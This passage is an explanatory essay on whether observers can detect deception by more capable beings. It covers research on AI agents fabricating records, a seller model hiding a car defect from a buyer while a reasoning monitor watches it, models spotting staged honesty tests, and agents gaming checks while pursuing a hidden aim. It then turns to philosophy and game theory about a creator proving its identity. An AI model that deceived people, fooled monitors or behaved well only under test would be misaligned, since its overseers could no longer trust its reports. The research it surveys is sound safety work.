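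FormalJudge uses a language model to break the task into small questions about the record and to answer the ones that software can't answer directly from it. It then translates the requirements into formal logic, and a program called a solver checks whether the answers satisfy them. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a customer planning a trip to Paris has $800 and says that if she flies, the hotel booking must begin on the day she arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay that begins on 15 March. A judge reading the whole record may see that the trip is within budget but miss the mismatched dates. FormalJudge checks the total against the budget, compares the two dates, and rejects the booking.

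The difference in accuracy matters to an observer who starts with a 10% suspicion of deception. If a judge errs at the same rate on honest and deceptive records, an accusation made with 66% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raises the suspicion to about 18%. At 94% accuracy, the ratio is about 16 and the suspicion rises to about 64%.

In a separate comparison with the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, a well-organised version of the record raised accuracy by about 8 to 9 points. Letting the judge write ordinary checking programs helped only slightly more, while FormalJudge added 24 to 31 points. The improvement was smaller, at 5 to 12 points, in a test of complicated bookings with many requirements.

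That comparison also suggests that the size of the gap doesn't fully explain the falling accuracy. Without FormalJudge, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly judged 71% of the smallest Qwen agent's records and 63% of the largest one's, although it was more capable than both. Larger agents seem to produce more convincing fabrications, which can fool even a more capable judge.

Zhou and colleagues sorted other records by how sophisticated the deception was, from failing to mention an error to building a chain of false reasoning with fake files. The simple omissions were harder to catch than the elaborate deceptions because they left fewer traces. This fits Yudkowsky's point that every additional lie gives observers something else to check.

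### Who decided which records were deceptive?

"Accuracy" in these experiments means agreement with a panel of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5), which Zhou and colleagues call the "God Judge". Each model assessed every record three times, and the majority verdict counted as the correct answer. If a fabrication fooled the panel, a judge that detected it would have been marked wrong.

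Claude Opus 4.5 was on the panel, yet judging alone it agreed with the panel on only 63–71% of the Qwen agents' records. The panel may have seen more of each record or received better instructions, but the disagreement is large enough to make the correct answers look less certain than a score of 96% suggests. The panel's models were also more capable than the Qwen agents they judged, and researchers studying a being more capable than every available judge would have no such panel.

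Most of FormalJudge's remaining errors came from the language model, which sometimes chose the wrong requirements or misread the record. The solver can't correct these errors. If the language model wrongly records the hotel date as 16 March, the solver will give a valid proof that this date satisfies the rule. The method also relies on a record of what the agent did and saw, so an agent that could falsify the record would control the evidence.

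An agent could also learn to satisfy the checks. Zhou and colleagues gave agents detailed feedback from FormalJudge on tasks that tested for unsafe behaviour, and after three rounds Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8%. This feedback is useful to an agent that means well, but they warn that someone could use the same knowledge to design an agent that meets every requirement while pursuing a hidden aim.

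### A buyer who gets a warning

Detecting a deception doesn't always protect the observer. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate the sale of a used 2016 Nissan Altima. The seller was asking $12,600. It had information that the transmission was beginning to fail and might need a $6,000 replacement within three to six months, but it was instructed to hide this. The buyer had only public information, including a guide price of $10,990 to $12,540.

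In some trials, a third model, with about 2 billion parameters, monitored the seller. It read the reasoning the seller wrote before each message, compared it with the message, and warned the buyer if the seller was hiding something. The monitor could therefore see something like the seller's private thoughts, which a car buyer could never do.

The clearest effect came when a buyer with 27 billion parameters faced a seller with 235 billion. The buyer walked away from about 8 of 100 negotiations without the monitor and 41 with it. When the researchers told the seller that a monitor might be reading its reasoning, the buyer walked away from 56, but the seller didn't become more honest. The monitor issued 109 warnings in those 100 negotiations, compared with 103 when the seller didn't know about it.

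The weakest buyer, with 2 billion parameters, usually bought the car from the 235-billion-parameter seller despite the warnings. When buyers did buy, the warnings tended to lower the price, but many still paid much more than the car was worth. A buyer also has to know how to use a warning, for example by subtracting the $6,000 repair from the guide price, which would have given an offer of roughly $5,000 to $6,500.

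The monitor issued 179 warnings about the smallest seller and between 83 and 108 about the larger ones. Larger models may have lied less, or they may have reasoned in ways the small monitor couldn't follow. False alarms also explain some of the difference. Coffey and colleagues checked 20 warnings for each type of seller and found that 65% were correct for the smallest, compared with 90% and 95% for the other two. If those rates held for all the warnings, about 116 would be correct for the smallest seller and between about 75 and 97 for the others.

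Nobody checked how many deceptions the monitor missed. Every seller had a defect to hide, so the experiment can't show how often the monitor would accuse an honest seller or how many good deals its warnings would ruin. Without those figures, a buyer can't tell how much a warning should change her mind. Coffey and colleagues don't report significance tests either, so the small rise from 103 to 109 may be due to chance.

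### Can anyone tell whether a detector works?

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples already known to be honest or deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples of strategic deception, the kind that matters most, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They leave open whether detectors can work, but argue that there is no good way to find out without these examples.

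Deception is hard to detect partly because something can mislead others without planning to. A stick insect's body fools predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without considering what its owner believes. You could test this by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a language model that produces a fake file might be trying to make the user believe something, or it might have learned that a finished-looking answer earns a reward.

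Role-play makes it harder to judge whether a model is deceiving anyone. Researchers often put a model in an imaginary situation that encourages lying. In one test from a set called MASK, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a novelist would. An actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't deceiving the audience, and the model may not have been deceiving anyone either. The same doubt applies to the used-car seller and the Houdinis, because they were following instructions.

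A prompt can also change what the model appears to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under questioning and was very hard to persuade otherwise. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief about its identity, its answer was an honest mistake, though someone who knew which model it was might label the answer a lie.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways round these problems. Researchers could look for statements that a model knows to be false, whether or not it means to deceive anyone, but they would still have to establish what it knows. They could instil a particular false belief by training the model on documents that treat it as true. This only works sometimes, and if they then train the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check whether it holds the belief by asking it. A belief that affects the model's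 other behaviour would be easier to confirm. Studying deception in ordinary use avoids artificial stories but leaves more possible explanations for what the model did.

If a model states in its written reasoning that it intends to deceive, researchers can use this as a clear example of deception. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down their plans. But a detector tested only on such examples might recognise only the written plan. It could then miss a more capable model that kept the plan out of its written reasoning, and the researchers would have labelled that model honest.

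*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, doesn't answer this objection, but it defines deception without reference to intention. It calls a signal deceptive if the signal leads the receiver to a belief that conflicts with the sender's own, and the receiver then acts on that belief in a way that benefits or could benefit the sender. Researchers using this definition wouldn't have to decide whether a model meant to mislead anyone, but they would still have to find out what the model believes in order to compare it with what the receiver believes.

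Even with good examples, a detector that looks inside a model needs something there that reliably accompanies deception. Interrogation works on people, to the extent that it does, because many of them become stressed when they lie. A language model might deceive without any single component that produces the deception, just as a chess program may often make a particular kind of attack without a single component that produces it.

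### When the observer's makers stage the evidence

The language model is also an observer in these tests, because researchers invented the situation and chose everything the model would read about it. To test whether models notice this, Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the opening instructions from MASK and asked whether a model would be likely to encounter them in real use. As a control, they asked the same question about instructions that real software developers had written.

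Larger and newer models generally rated most of the MASK situations as unconvincing. Every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK instructions as much less plausible than the real ones. The real instructions are an important control. A model that called everything a test would catch every test, so we can say a model recognises the staging only if it reacts differently to real instructions.

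Asking whether something is realistic may itself raise suspicion, so Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro a less leading question about what job the writer of such instructions would most likely have. It very often suggested an AI safety researcher or a machine-learning engineer for the MASK situations, but seldom for the real instructions. So besides finding the MASK situations odd, it often made a good guess about who had staged them.

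Neither question shows what a model would notice without prompting. The theatrical details in Gemini's answer to the President suggest that it was treating the situation as fiction before anyone asked. It also dropped the role almost every time someone told it to stop roleplaying and describe itself, but a model can follow that instruction without having already realized that the situation was staged.

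The instructions telling Gemini that it was Qwen were much more successful. The models rated them as far more plausible than those in MASK, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them lower ratings than the others did. The false claim was modest, and nothing else in the conversation contradicted it. The effect disappeared when Smith and colleagues changed the wording to "Pretend you are Qwen", gave Gemini a more far-fetched character to play, or showed it convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen. An unlikely story or an open admission of pretence revealed the staging, but a small change to one fact that the model couldn't check went unnoticed.

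If a more capable being recognises an honesty test, it can behave well until the test is over. The observer would then have a long record of honest answers that a deceiver would have been just as likely to give as an honest being.

### How large were the gaps?

The largest agent that Zhou and colleagues tested had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest judge. The 235-billion-parameter car seller had more than a hundred times as many as either the smallest buyer it faced or the monitor. But parameters are a crude measure of ability, and all of these models learned from much the same kinds of human writing. The 400-point gap in the oversight games corresponds to odds of only 10 to 1 under the Elo formula, and Engels and colleagues reached even that gap by calculation.

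Over this range, judges relying on their own reasoning became less accurate as agents grew, and breaking the question into smaller checks prevented most of the decline. In the four oversight games, greater ability sometimes helped the deceiver more and sometimes helped the observer more. None of these results gives a figure for how well an observer would detect deception by a being as far beyond it as a god or a simulator would be. Extrapolating that far would require knowing whether skill at deception stops improving at some level of ability, as skill at noughts and crosses does, or keeps improving. The calculations for the four games assume that it keeps improving.

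Measuring detection across a much larger gap in ability would also require someone to know the right answers. Researchers could know them by giving a very weak observer a task they fully understand, as they do when they stage a situation for a language model. This wouldn't work for testing the most capable observer they have.

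## Can a being prove that it is the creator?

A being that claimed to have made the universe could offer to demonstrate its power. In *Could An Omnipotent Being Prove It?*, Sanchez (2010) imagines God taking you back to the beginning of creation, where you watch him make the galaxies, the Earth and the first people. Sanchez thinks even this wouldn't prove that God was omnipotent, because a being that could feed experiences into a human nervous system could make you see the same things with far less than complete mastery of space, time and matter.

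The argument also covers the claim to be the creator:

1. A demonstration can convince a human observer only through what she perceives, remembers and understands.
2. A being that controlled her perception could give her the same experience without having made anything.
3. The demonstration is therefore evidence of great power, but it doesn't show that the power is supreme or that the being made the world.

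Even if we could trust our senses, watching a being create a new planet wouldn't tell us who made this one. Similarly, seeing a potter make a pot shows you that he can make pots, but not that he made the one in your kitchen. Supreme power is also hard to prove because, as Sanchez points out, people can only test for feats they can observe and understand. A being slightly less powerful than God might do everything we thought of asking for, yet be unable to perform some twelve-dimensional feat that would never occur to us.

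### Recognising God's voice

Immanuel Kant made a similar argument in *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798). He held that if God really spoke to someone, that person could never know it was God, because nobody can grasp an infinite being through the senses and tell it apart from finite ones.

Kant did think a listener could be sure that a voice was not God's if it commanded something immoral. His example was Abraham, whom God orders in the Book of Genesis to sacrifice his son Isaac. Kant thought Abraham should have replied that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's. Kant had already raised this question of certainty in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he asked whether an inquisitor could be convinced enough of a revealed doctrine, and of its meaning, to kill someone because of it (quoted in Bernard, 2015, *What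 Did Abraham Actually Know?*). Kant's test cannot confirm that a voice is God's, because anyone could give a decent command.

In the twentieth century, aliens became the usual example of an impostor. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's third law states that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Shermer (2002), in *Shermer's Last Law*, adapts it to say that any sufficiently advanced extraterrestrial intelligence is indistinguishable from God. Western religions usually describe God as all-knowing and all-powerful. Shermer argues that our own knowledge and power are so limited that we couldn't tell a being with unlimited amounts of both from one that had vastly more than we do.

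He also argues that any aliens we met would probably be far ahead of us. Technology develops much faster than species evolve, and space is so empty that we are very unlikely to meet a civilisation at about our own stage. We would be like a *Homo erectus* from a million years ago handed a computer and a mobile phone. This argument doesn't imply that we are likely to meet aliens at all.

The blog post *how could we be convinced?* (2018) considers a message in fire across the sky that each person sees in their own language. It suggests that a committed atheist would sooner attribute the message to a powerful alien civilisation with a weird sense of humour, and might wonder why God would reveal himself only to people who can read. The Harvard Crimson's *Nozick* (1988) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick likewise argued in a talk that if God told people he existed, the statement could have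 come from aliens, and if he arranged the motion of elementary particles into a pattern, the pattern could be a fluke.

### Ten to one before and after

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 98.9% chance that no being with enormous powers exists, a 1% chance that a being lesser than the creator is at work, and a 0.1% chance that the creator is. She then sees the stars rearrange themselves into a sentence. If no such being exists, the probability of this experience is one in a million, since she might be ill or the victim of an elaborate human trick. If either the lesser being or the creator is at work, the probability is one half.

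To find the new probabilities, she multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the wonder, then divides each product by their total:

| | Before | Probability of the wonder | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such being | 98.9% | 0.000001 | 0.000000989 | 0.02% |
| Lesser being | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 90.9% |
| Creator | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 9.1% |

The wonder makes it almost certain that some powerful being is at work, and it makes the creator about 90 times more probable. But the lesser being is still ten times as probable as the creator, as it was at the start, because both were equally likely to produce the wonder (a likelihood ratio of 1). Further wonders would leave the odds at ten to one if both beings were equally likely to produce those too.

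To change those odds, the observer needs a reason to think that one of the beings would be less likely to produce such wonders. The table below shows how much the odds would shift if lesser beings seldom produced them and the creator's probability stayed at one half.

| Probability that a lesser being would do it | Lesser being afterwards | Creator afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
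| 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 9.1% | 90.7% |

A wonder can prove that a being is the creator only if there is reason to think that lesser beings couldn't or wouldn't produce it. Making the wonder more spectacular doesn't provide that reason if, as Sanchez argues, a being that controls perception can fake a spectacular wonder as easily as a modest one.

The creator might also be less likely than a lesser being to make a spectacular display. In *The Real Message in the Sky*, a reply to a proposal about cosmic messages, Scott and Zibin say they would expect any creator to be subtler than to advertise on billboards. If the creator had a 0.5% chance of rearranging the stars and a lesser being had a 50% chance, seeing them rearranged would leave the creator's probability at about 0.1%, where it started.

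The biologist Jerry Coyne says that miraculous evidence could persuade him to accept a god provisionally, even though aliens might turn out to be responsible. Shermer (2012) disagrees in *God, ET, and the Supernatural*, arguing that anything science could detect would be part of nature, so it could at most discover a very advanced natural being. Coyne is right that a provisional conclusion is still useful, but given the probabilities above, he should provisionally accept the lesser being. Shermer's argument is mostly about what to call the being. He mentions speculation that advanced aliens could make universes, and a being that had made ours would be our creator whether or not Shermer counted it as natural.

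### Why power doesn't vouch for honesty

If honest and dishonest beings are equally able and willing to rearrange the stars, an observer who sees a being do it learns nothing about whether that being is honest. If she thought beforehand that half of all such beings were liars, she should still think so afterwards.

A being's power can also weaken the evidence for its claims. Suppose a stranger says he can foresee the future, and correctly predicts that a certain bridge will collapse at noon the next day. If a genuine seer is always right and an ordinary fraud has a 1% chance of being right, the collapse is 100 times as likely if the stranger is a seer as if he is a fraud. But a fraud with the power to bring down bridges could also be right every time, which would reduce the ratio to 1. The same applies to documents he could forge and witnesses whose memories he could alter. An observer who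 becomes convinced of a being's power therefore has to check whether it could have arranged any of the evidence that earlier led her to trust it.

### Could the creator itself be sure?

The being that makes the claim also faces the identification problem. As Bass argued, even someone who could prove that there is only one uncreated being wouldn't know from that proof that they were that being.

Bass calls the holder of such a proof the Arguer. The Arguer might remember an infinite past and still be wrong to think it was the uncreated being, because something else could have been keeping it in existence all along without its knowledge. The Arguer also couldn't show that it was all-powerful by pointing out that it had always got its way, because it might never have tried anything beyond its powers, or might have had secret help when it did. Bass thinks perfect goodness and indestructibility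 raise the same problem, so the Arguer can't use one divine attribute to establish another.

Sanchez asks similar questions about God, and says a short story by Nozick illustrates them. A lucid dreamer can do anything he imagines until he wakes up, and God might likewise control everything in his own corner of a larger reality. He might feel omniscient because he knew of no question he couldn't answer, yet be unaware of whole areas of knowledge.

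A believer could reply that God may know who he is directly, just as people usually know who they are without inferring it from evidence. This seems reasonable for "I exist" or "I am thinking about galaxies", but "nothing is greater than I am" is partly a claim about everything else, which looking inward doesn't settle. One reader of Sanchez's post suggested a way around this, drawing on the philosopher Baruch Spinoza. If every truth is necessary, an infinite mind might find all of them as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2, including the truth that there is nothing further to know. The reader doubted that every truth is necessary but couldn't rule it out.

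Bass's problem is most damaging to omniscience, because a being that doesn't know it is omniscient is missing a fact, and so isn't omniscient. A being could be all-powerful, or could have made our world, without knowing it. "I made this world" is also a more modest claim than "I am supreme", and a creator with a reliable memory might know it made the world because it remembers doing so. But that creator could also honestly claim that nothing had made it, and be wrong. Even an observer certain of the creator's honesty would have to ask how it could know that nothing had made it.

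### A message in the oldest light

Perhaps a creator could leave a signature that nobody else could have written. In *Message in the Sky*, Hsu and Zee propose looking for one in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe. This radiation reaches us from every direction, and its temperature varies across the sky by about one part in 100,000.

Hsu and Zee ask where a creator would put a message for everybody, without arguing that a creator exists. They reject the human genome and the rocks of the Grand Canyon because neither would reach other civilisations. They propose the cosmic background radiation, which any technologically advanced civilisation can observe. They add that because widely separated regions of the sky are out of causal contact, only a being "present at the creation" could have written across all of them.

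Hsu and Zee suggest a message that describes the symmetries behind the forces of nature. Mathematicians can write such symmetries as grids of numbers, and the grids in this message would contain only 2, −1 and 0. A creator could represent these three numbers by making the temperature variations at a given angular scale stronger than average, weaker than average or exactly average. It would do this by adjusting the laws governing the universe's first expansion, and wouldn't have to intervene again.

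A message like this would be hard to dismiss as chance. One proposed example is a grid of 36 numbers, each written as one of three symbols. If the three symbols were equally likely, random variation would produce that exact grid in a given place about once in 10¹⁷ tries.

Scott and Zibin object that such a message wouldn't be universal. Each observer sees radiation from a different shell of the early universe, so distant civilisations measure different variations, which also change slowly over time. They estimate that the part all observers share could hold roughly 300 bits (binary digits), compared with Hsu and Zee's upper limit of 100,000. They compare a longer message to one hidden in this morning's tea leaves, since only particular observers at a particular time could read it.

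Hippke (2020) carried out the search in *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum*, using data from the Planck and WMAP satellites. He compared the strength of the variations at each angular scale with the prediction of the standard model of the universe, and wrote 1 where it was higher and 0 where it was lower. He estimates that a message could contain about 1,000 bits, within a factor of a few.

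The first 500 digits contained 254 of one kind and 246 of the other, about what a fair coin would give. Hippke compared the stream with the binary digits of π, *e*, the golden ratio and the square root of 2, then again with the 0s and 1s swapped. He also looked up parts of it in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. He found no meaningful message. The stream also passed a standard set of tests for random numbers, which counts against a simple message such as a short repeating sequence.

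Anyone who searches in so many ways will find some matches by luck. In a random stream of 1,000 bits, the first ten bits of π should appear about once. A searcher who looks for four constants, and also for each one with its 0s and 1s swapped, should expect about eight ten-bit matches. But the chance of finding the first 50 bits of any of them is only about one in 140 billion.

Errors in the data make it harder to find a real message. The two satellites agreed on 409 of the first 500 bits but on only 294 of the next 500, where random guessing would produce about 250 matches. Hippke estimates that a bit has roughly a 90% chance of being correct where the satellites agree and a 60% chance where they don't. Even in the first 500 bits, a 50-bit message would therefore contain about eight errors, so a search for an exact match would almost certainly miss it. Hippke also leaves open the possibility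 that he printed a message correctly but failed to understand it.

Even if someone found a clear message, a lesser being might have forged it. The argument about regions out of contact applies only to a being that would have to reach those regions to write the message. A being near the Earth could alter the microwaves just before they reached our satellites, or alter the data afterwards. We might expose a local forgery by comparing our observations with those of a distant civilisation, but if Scott and Zibin are right, that civilisation would see a different sky even without a forgery.

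A genuine message wouldn't settle who made the universe either. Its sender could have had access to the universe as it formed without having made it, just as someone can write their name in wet cement without having laid the pavement. Hsu and Zee also imagine "Ultimate Designers all the way up", with our creator as a teenager doing a school science project in a larger universe that might have its own designer.

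A message could still help to identify a being that turned up later. Suppose the sky contained a 300-digit number, which would just about fit into 1,000 bits, and the being told us its two prime factors. We could check them by multiplying. If they were correct, the being probably wrote the number, learned the factors from whoever did, or worked them out with computing power far beyond ours. A being this capable might well have worked them out. Even if we could rule that out, we would only have linked the being to the message, and would still not know whether it made the universe.

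### A message in pi

Hippke notes that his randomness tests wouldn't have detected the digits of π in the sky, because mathematicians believe, though they haven't proved, that those digits are statistically random. In Carl Sagan's novel *Contact* (1985), whoever made the universe left a signature in π itself. A computer calculating the digits in base 11 finds a long run of 0s and 1s that forms a picture of a circle when laid out in rows.

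If the digits of π behave like random ones, every finite picture should appear in them somewhere, so a picture's significance depends on how early it appears. In base 10, six 9s in a row begin at the 762nd decimal place. The chance of six identical digits starting that early in a random string is about 0.7%, but people would have been equally struck by 123456 and many other sequences, so the chance of some striking sequence appearing that early is higher.

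A picture could be far more convincing. A particular 10-by-10 grid of base-11 digits should turn up about once in every 10¹⁰⁴ digits. Even if we accepted a trillion different grids as messages, the chance of finding one in the first hundred trillion digits would be less than 1 in 10⁷⁸. A being with enormous computing power might find a picture extremely far out and claim to have put it there. This wouldn't impress anyone who understood the odds, because the number giving the position of a 100-digit picture would typically have about as many digits as the picture.

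No lesser being could forge the digits of π, but it is hard to see how a creator could choose them either. A creator might give space a different geometry, so that measured circles had a different ratio of circumference to diameter, but the number mathematicians calculate as π would stay the same. If nobody could have made its digits different, a circle in them is exactly as likely with a creator as without one, and the likelihood ratio is 1. Hsu and Zee find the idea of a message in π appealing, but say they can't judge whether it is feasible without a way to measure how mathematics might have been different.

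A being could, however, make our computers report a circle that isn't there. People could guard against this by repeating the calculation with different methods on separate machines. If every check found the circle, an observer would still have to decide whether the being had chosen the truths of mathematics or had corrupted all the machines and everyone who checked them. Corrupting the machines and people would take much less power, so Sanchez's argument applies here too.

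### Miracles as credentials

Religious thinkers have long treated miracles as evidence that a messenger was sent by God. In the Book of Exodus, Pharaoh's magicians match several of the wonders performed through Moses, including turning a staff into a snake. When they fail to produce gnats, they conclude that they are seeing the finger of God. John Locke used this story in *A Discourse of Miracles* to argue that spectators could reasonably side with the greater power, because God would not let a lesser one outdo him in support of a falsehood. Without that assumption, the contest shows only that the power behind Moses was greater than that of the magicians present.

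The philosopher Richard Swinburne compares a fitting miracle to a signature. In his view, God keeps the laws of nature operating, so an event that breaks them in support of a teacher is a sign of God's approval. The teaching must also be something a good God might want to reveal.

This supplies the missing reason to think that lesser beings would not produce the wonder, but it applies to only part of the 1% in the example. Suppose half of that 1% belongs to lesser beings in a world that God governs, and half to lesser beings in a world without God. If God never lets an impostor succeed, the observer can rule out the first half. Nothing would restrain the lesser beings in the godless world, so the odds against the creator would fall only from ten to one to five to one, which gives the creator a probability of about 17%. The observer would also have to tell a real break in the laws of nature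 from a use of laws she didn't know about, which is the difficulty Clarke's law describes.

Swinburne's further reply concerns the starting probabilities. Sanchez considers a lesser being the simpler explanation because it needs less power. Swinburne thinks unlimited power is simpler than any particular limit, because we would have to explain why the limit lies where it does. An observer who agreed might start with a probability of 1% for the creator and 0.1% for a lesser being. After the same wonder, the probability of the creator would be about 91%. A miracle can therefore reasonably persuade someone who already has good arguments for preferring God to lesser beings, but it can't replace those arguments.

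People also accept claims of identity every day without proof. A woman who hears her brother's voice on the telephone is right to believe it is him, although a skilled mimic could fool her, because such mimics are rare and she has known the voice all her life. A border guard accepts a passport because an office checked the holder's identity before issuing it. A being that claims to be the creator cannot be checked in either way, because nobody already knows the creator's voice and no office has verified the creator's identity. If the same being came back many times, people might learn to recognise it as reliably as the woman recognises her brother, but that would not show that it made the world.

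Kant and Nozick both thought that faith didn't need proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Religion*, Kant denied that religious knowledge was possible partly to protect faith, which he considered essential to an earnest moral life. In the talk that The Harvard Crimson reported, Nozick suggested that faith might be trust in one's own deepest responses, the belief that an encounter wouldn't have been so moving if it weren't divine. But a being that could imitate the creation of the galaxies could presumably also make an encounter feel that moving.

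On Nozick's own theory, a person knows something only if, roughly, they would not have believed it had it been false. Mawson argues that people who accept both this theory and a traditional libertarian view of free will should probably not think they know that God exists, at least at first, if they came to believe in him solely through an experience they take to be his self-revelation. Their belief fails Nozick's requirement if a lesser being would have produced the same experience in a world without God, because they would then have believed anyway.

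## Would a superior being's conduct reveal what it is?

A being that never offers a proof might still reveal what it is by how it behaves. The political scientist Steven Brams has used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to study this possibility. His book *Superior Beings* (1983, second edition 2007) examines how an all-knowing, all-powerful, immortal and incomprehensible being would act differently from us, and whether we could know. He returned to the question in *Divine Games* (2018).

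Brams turns these attributes into abilities a player could have in a game. An omniscient player can predict the other's choice before play begins. One form of omnipotence, which he calls moving power, lets a player keep changing its choice after the other has had to stop. Immortality matters when the game repeats, because a being with an endless future can carry out a threat that harms itself today if this makes people believe its later threats. An incomprehensible being acts in ways that other players can't predict.

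These powers are more modest than those of God as classically conceived. Brams says in *Divine Games*, as quoted in the magazine Open, that his superior being's omniscience and omnipotence "are not absolute". A being that could change the person's choice at will would not need to play a game with them.

### A being that would rather stay hidden

Brams's best-known example is the Revelation Game, which he called the Belief Game in *Belief in God* (1982). A superior being chooses whether to reveal itself, and a person chooses either to believe that it exists or to suspend judgement, as an agnostic does. The being's first goal is for the person to believe, and its second is to stay hidden. The person mainly wants the evidence to support her choice, and her second wish is to believe.

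Each pair of numbers below ranks an outcome from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the being's ranking first:

| | Person believes | Person does not believe |
|---|---|---|
| Being reveals itself | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Being stays hidden | 4, 2 | 2, 3 |

If the person believes, the being gets its best outcome by hiding and its second best by revealing itself. If she doesn't believe, hiding is again better for the being, with a payoff of 2 rather than 1. The being should therefore hide whether or not she believes. A person who knows the being's preferences can work this out, so she only has to compare the two outcomes in the bottom row, where the being hides. She prefers not believing, which gives her 3 rather than 2.

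So the being stays hidden and the person doesn't believe. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by changing only their own choice. Both would prefer revelation with belief, which the being ranks 3 and the person ranks 4, where 4 is best. But that outcome isn't stable, because once the person believed, the being would gain by hiding again.

Brams acknowledges that the person can't tell whether the being is hiding or doesn't exist. A being with these preferences would certainly hide, so silence is evidence only against beings that would have revealed themselves. *The Concealment Argument* similarly concludes that any effort to prove God's existence will fail. It would fail if there were no God, or if a sufficiently powerful God wanted to stay hidden.

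With the same preferences, changing the rules can change the outcome:

| Rule | Outcome | Being, person |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | Hidden, no belief | 2, 3 |
| The being foresees the person's choice | Hidden, no belief | 2, 3 |
| The being chooses first and the person sees its choice | Revealed, belief | 3, 4 |
| The person foresees the being's choice, and the being knows this | Revealed, belief | 3, 4 |
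| The being can outlast the person | Hidden, belief | 4, 2 |

Omniscience doesn't help the being, because it would hide itself whatever it foresaw the person doing. If the person had foresight, both would benefit, since the being would know that if it hid, she wouldn't believe in it. Brams finds such foresight implausible. He also doubts that an agnostic would expect the being to move first, since she isn't sure it exists.

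The last row comes from *The revelation game* (2011), in which Brams lets the players take turns changing their choices over a long period. The being reveals itself, the person comes to believe, the being withdraws, and her belief fades until the being reveals itself again. If she has to give up first, she can stop only where the next move is hers, which is either at disbelief despite a revelation (which she ranks 1) or at belief without evidence (which she ranks 2). She chooses belief without evidence, which is the outcome the being most wants.

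Brams suggests that this cycle may reflect how religious belief has declined and revived over the centuries. But people's enthusiasm for many things rises and falls without a hidden being causing it, so such a cycle would be weak evidence that one exists.

The being could also get its favourite outcome by lying about what it prefers. The person stops believing because she knows it would rather hide. If it convinced her that it preferred to reveal itself, she would believe because she expected evidence, and it could then stay hidden. If it promised to appear but gave no date, she might wait for a long time.

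### When superior powers make a difference

Brams calls a superior being undecidable if the person playing against it can't tell whether it is superior. This happens when the being can do no better than an ordinary player in its position.

Foresight is easy to notice in matching pennies. Two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains, a player who can predict the other's choice will win. Suppose you choose at random each time and think there is one chance in 10,000 that your opponent can foresee your choices. An ordinary opponent has one chance in 1,024 of winning ten rounds in a row. Losing ten straight rounds would raise your estimate to about 9%, and losing 20 would raise it to about 99%. You would still have to consider whether your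 opponent was using a hidden camera to see your choices.

In other games, foresight makes no difference. Suppose you and a stranger each have a seat on a crowded train, and each of you can keep it or offer it to the other. If only one of you gets up, the other can stretch out across both seats. If you both get up, other passengers take the seats. With the stranger's ranking first, the outcomes are:

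| | You keep your seat | You give it up |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger keeps its seat | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Stranger gives it up | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |

Each of you does better by staying seated, whatever the other does, so a stranger who could read your mind would stay seated like anyone else. The stranger couldn't wear you down by repeatedly changing its choice either, because you would never have a reason to get up.

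Brams looked at all 78 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In 57 of these, no single outcome is best for both players. Brams found that in 31 of the 57, none of three kinds of power would distinguish a superior being from an ordinary one. The three are moving power, staying power (the ability to delay a choice until the other player has chosen) and the power to make threats.

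This doesn't mean that a superior being would look ordinary 31 times out of 57 in real life, because nobody knows which games it would play. Games with only two choices also leave little room for skill, unlike chess, where a far better player stands out after a few games.

A capable being could also choose to look ordinary. Brams repeats a Princeton joke that John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, was a demigod who had studied human beings so closely that he could imitate them perfectly. A being that could win every round of matching pennies could deliberately lose half of them, so an average record doesn't rule out foresight, even though a long winning streak can reveal it.

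A being may also have a reason to act at random. If a person is trying to predict it and it wants to stay unpredictable, their situation is much like the game of matching pennies, where any pattern gives the opponent an advantage. Brams argues that arbitrary behaviour can be rational for a superior being in some games. Its actions might then look to an observer like chance events that nobody caused.

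### Why a being might hide its omniscience

In some games, an omniscient player does worse if its opponent knows about its omniscience. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. One example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Each driver's outcomes, from best to worst, are driving on while the other swerves, both swerving, swerving alone, and crashing.

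Suppose a woman knows that the other driver can foresee her choice, and she decides to drive on. The other driver foresees this and must swerve or crash, so it swerves and she wins. Driving on against an ordinary driver would be much riskier, because he might not know what she had decided and might drive on too.

In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, Brams finds that six of the 78 games, including Chicken, have this property. In two others, the ordinary player can put the omniscient one at a disadvantage but only gets her own second-best outcome. The paradox is therefore uncommon, but it gives a being a motive to conceal its foresight, because the woman couldn't exploit it if she didn't know about it.

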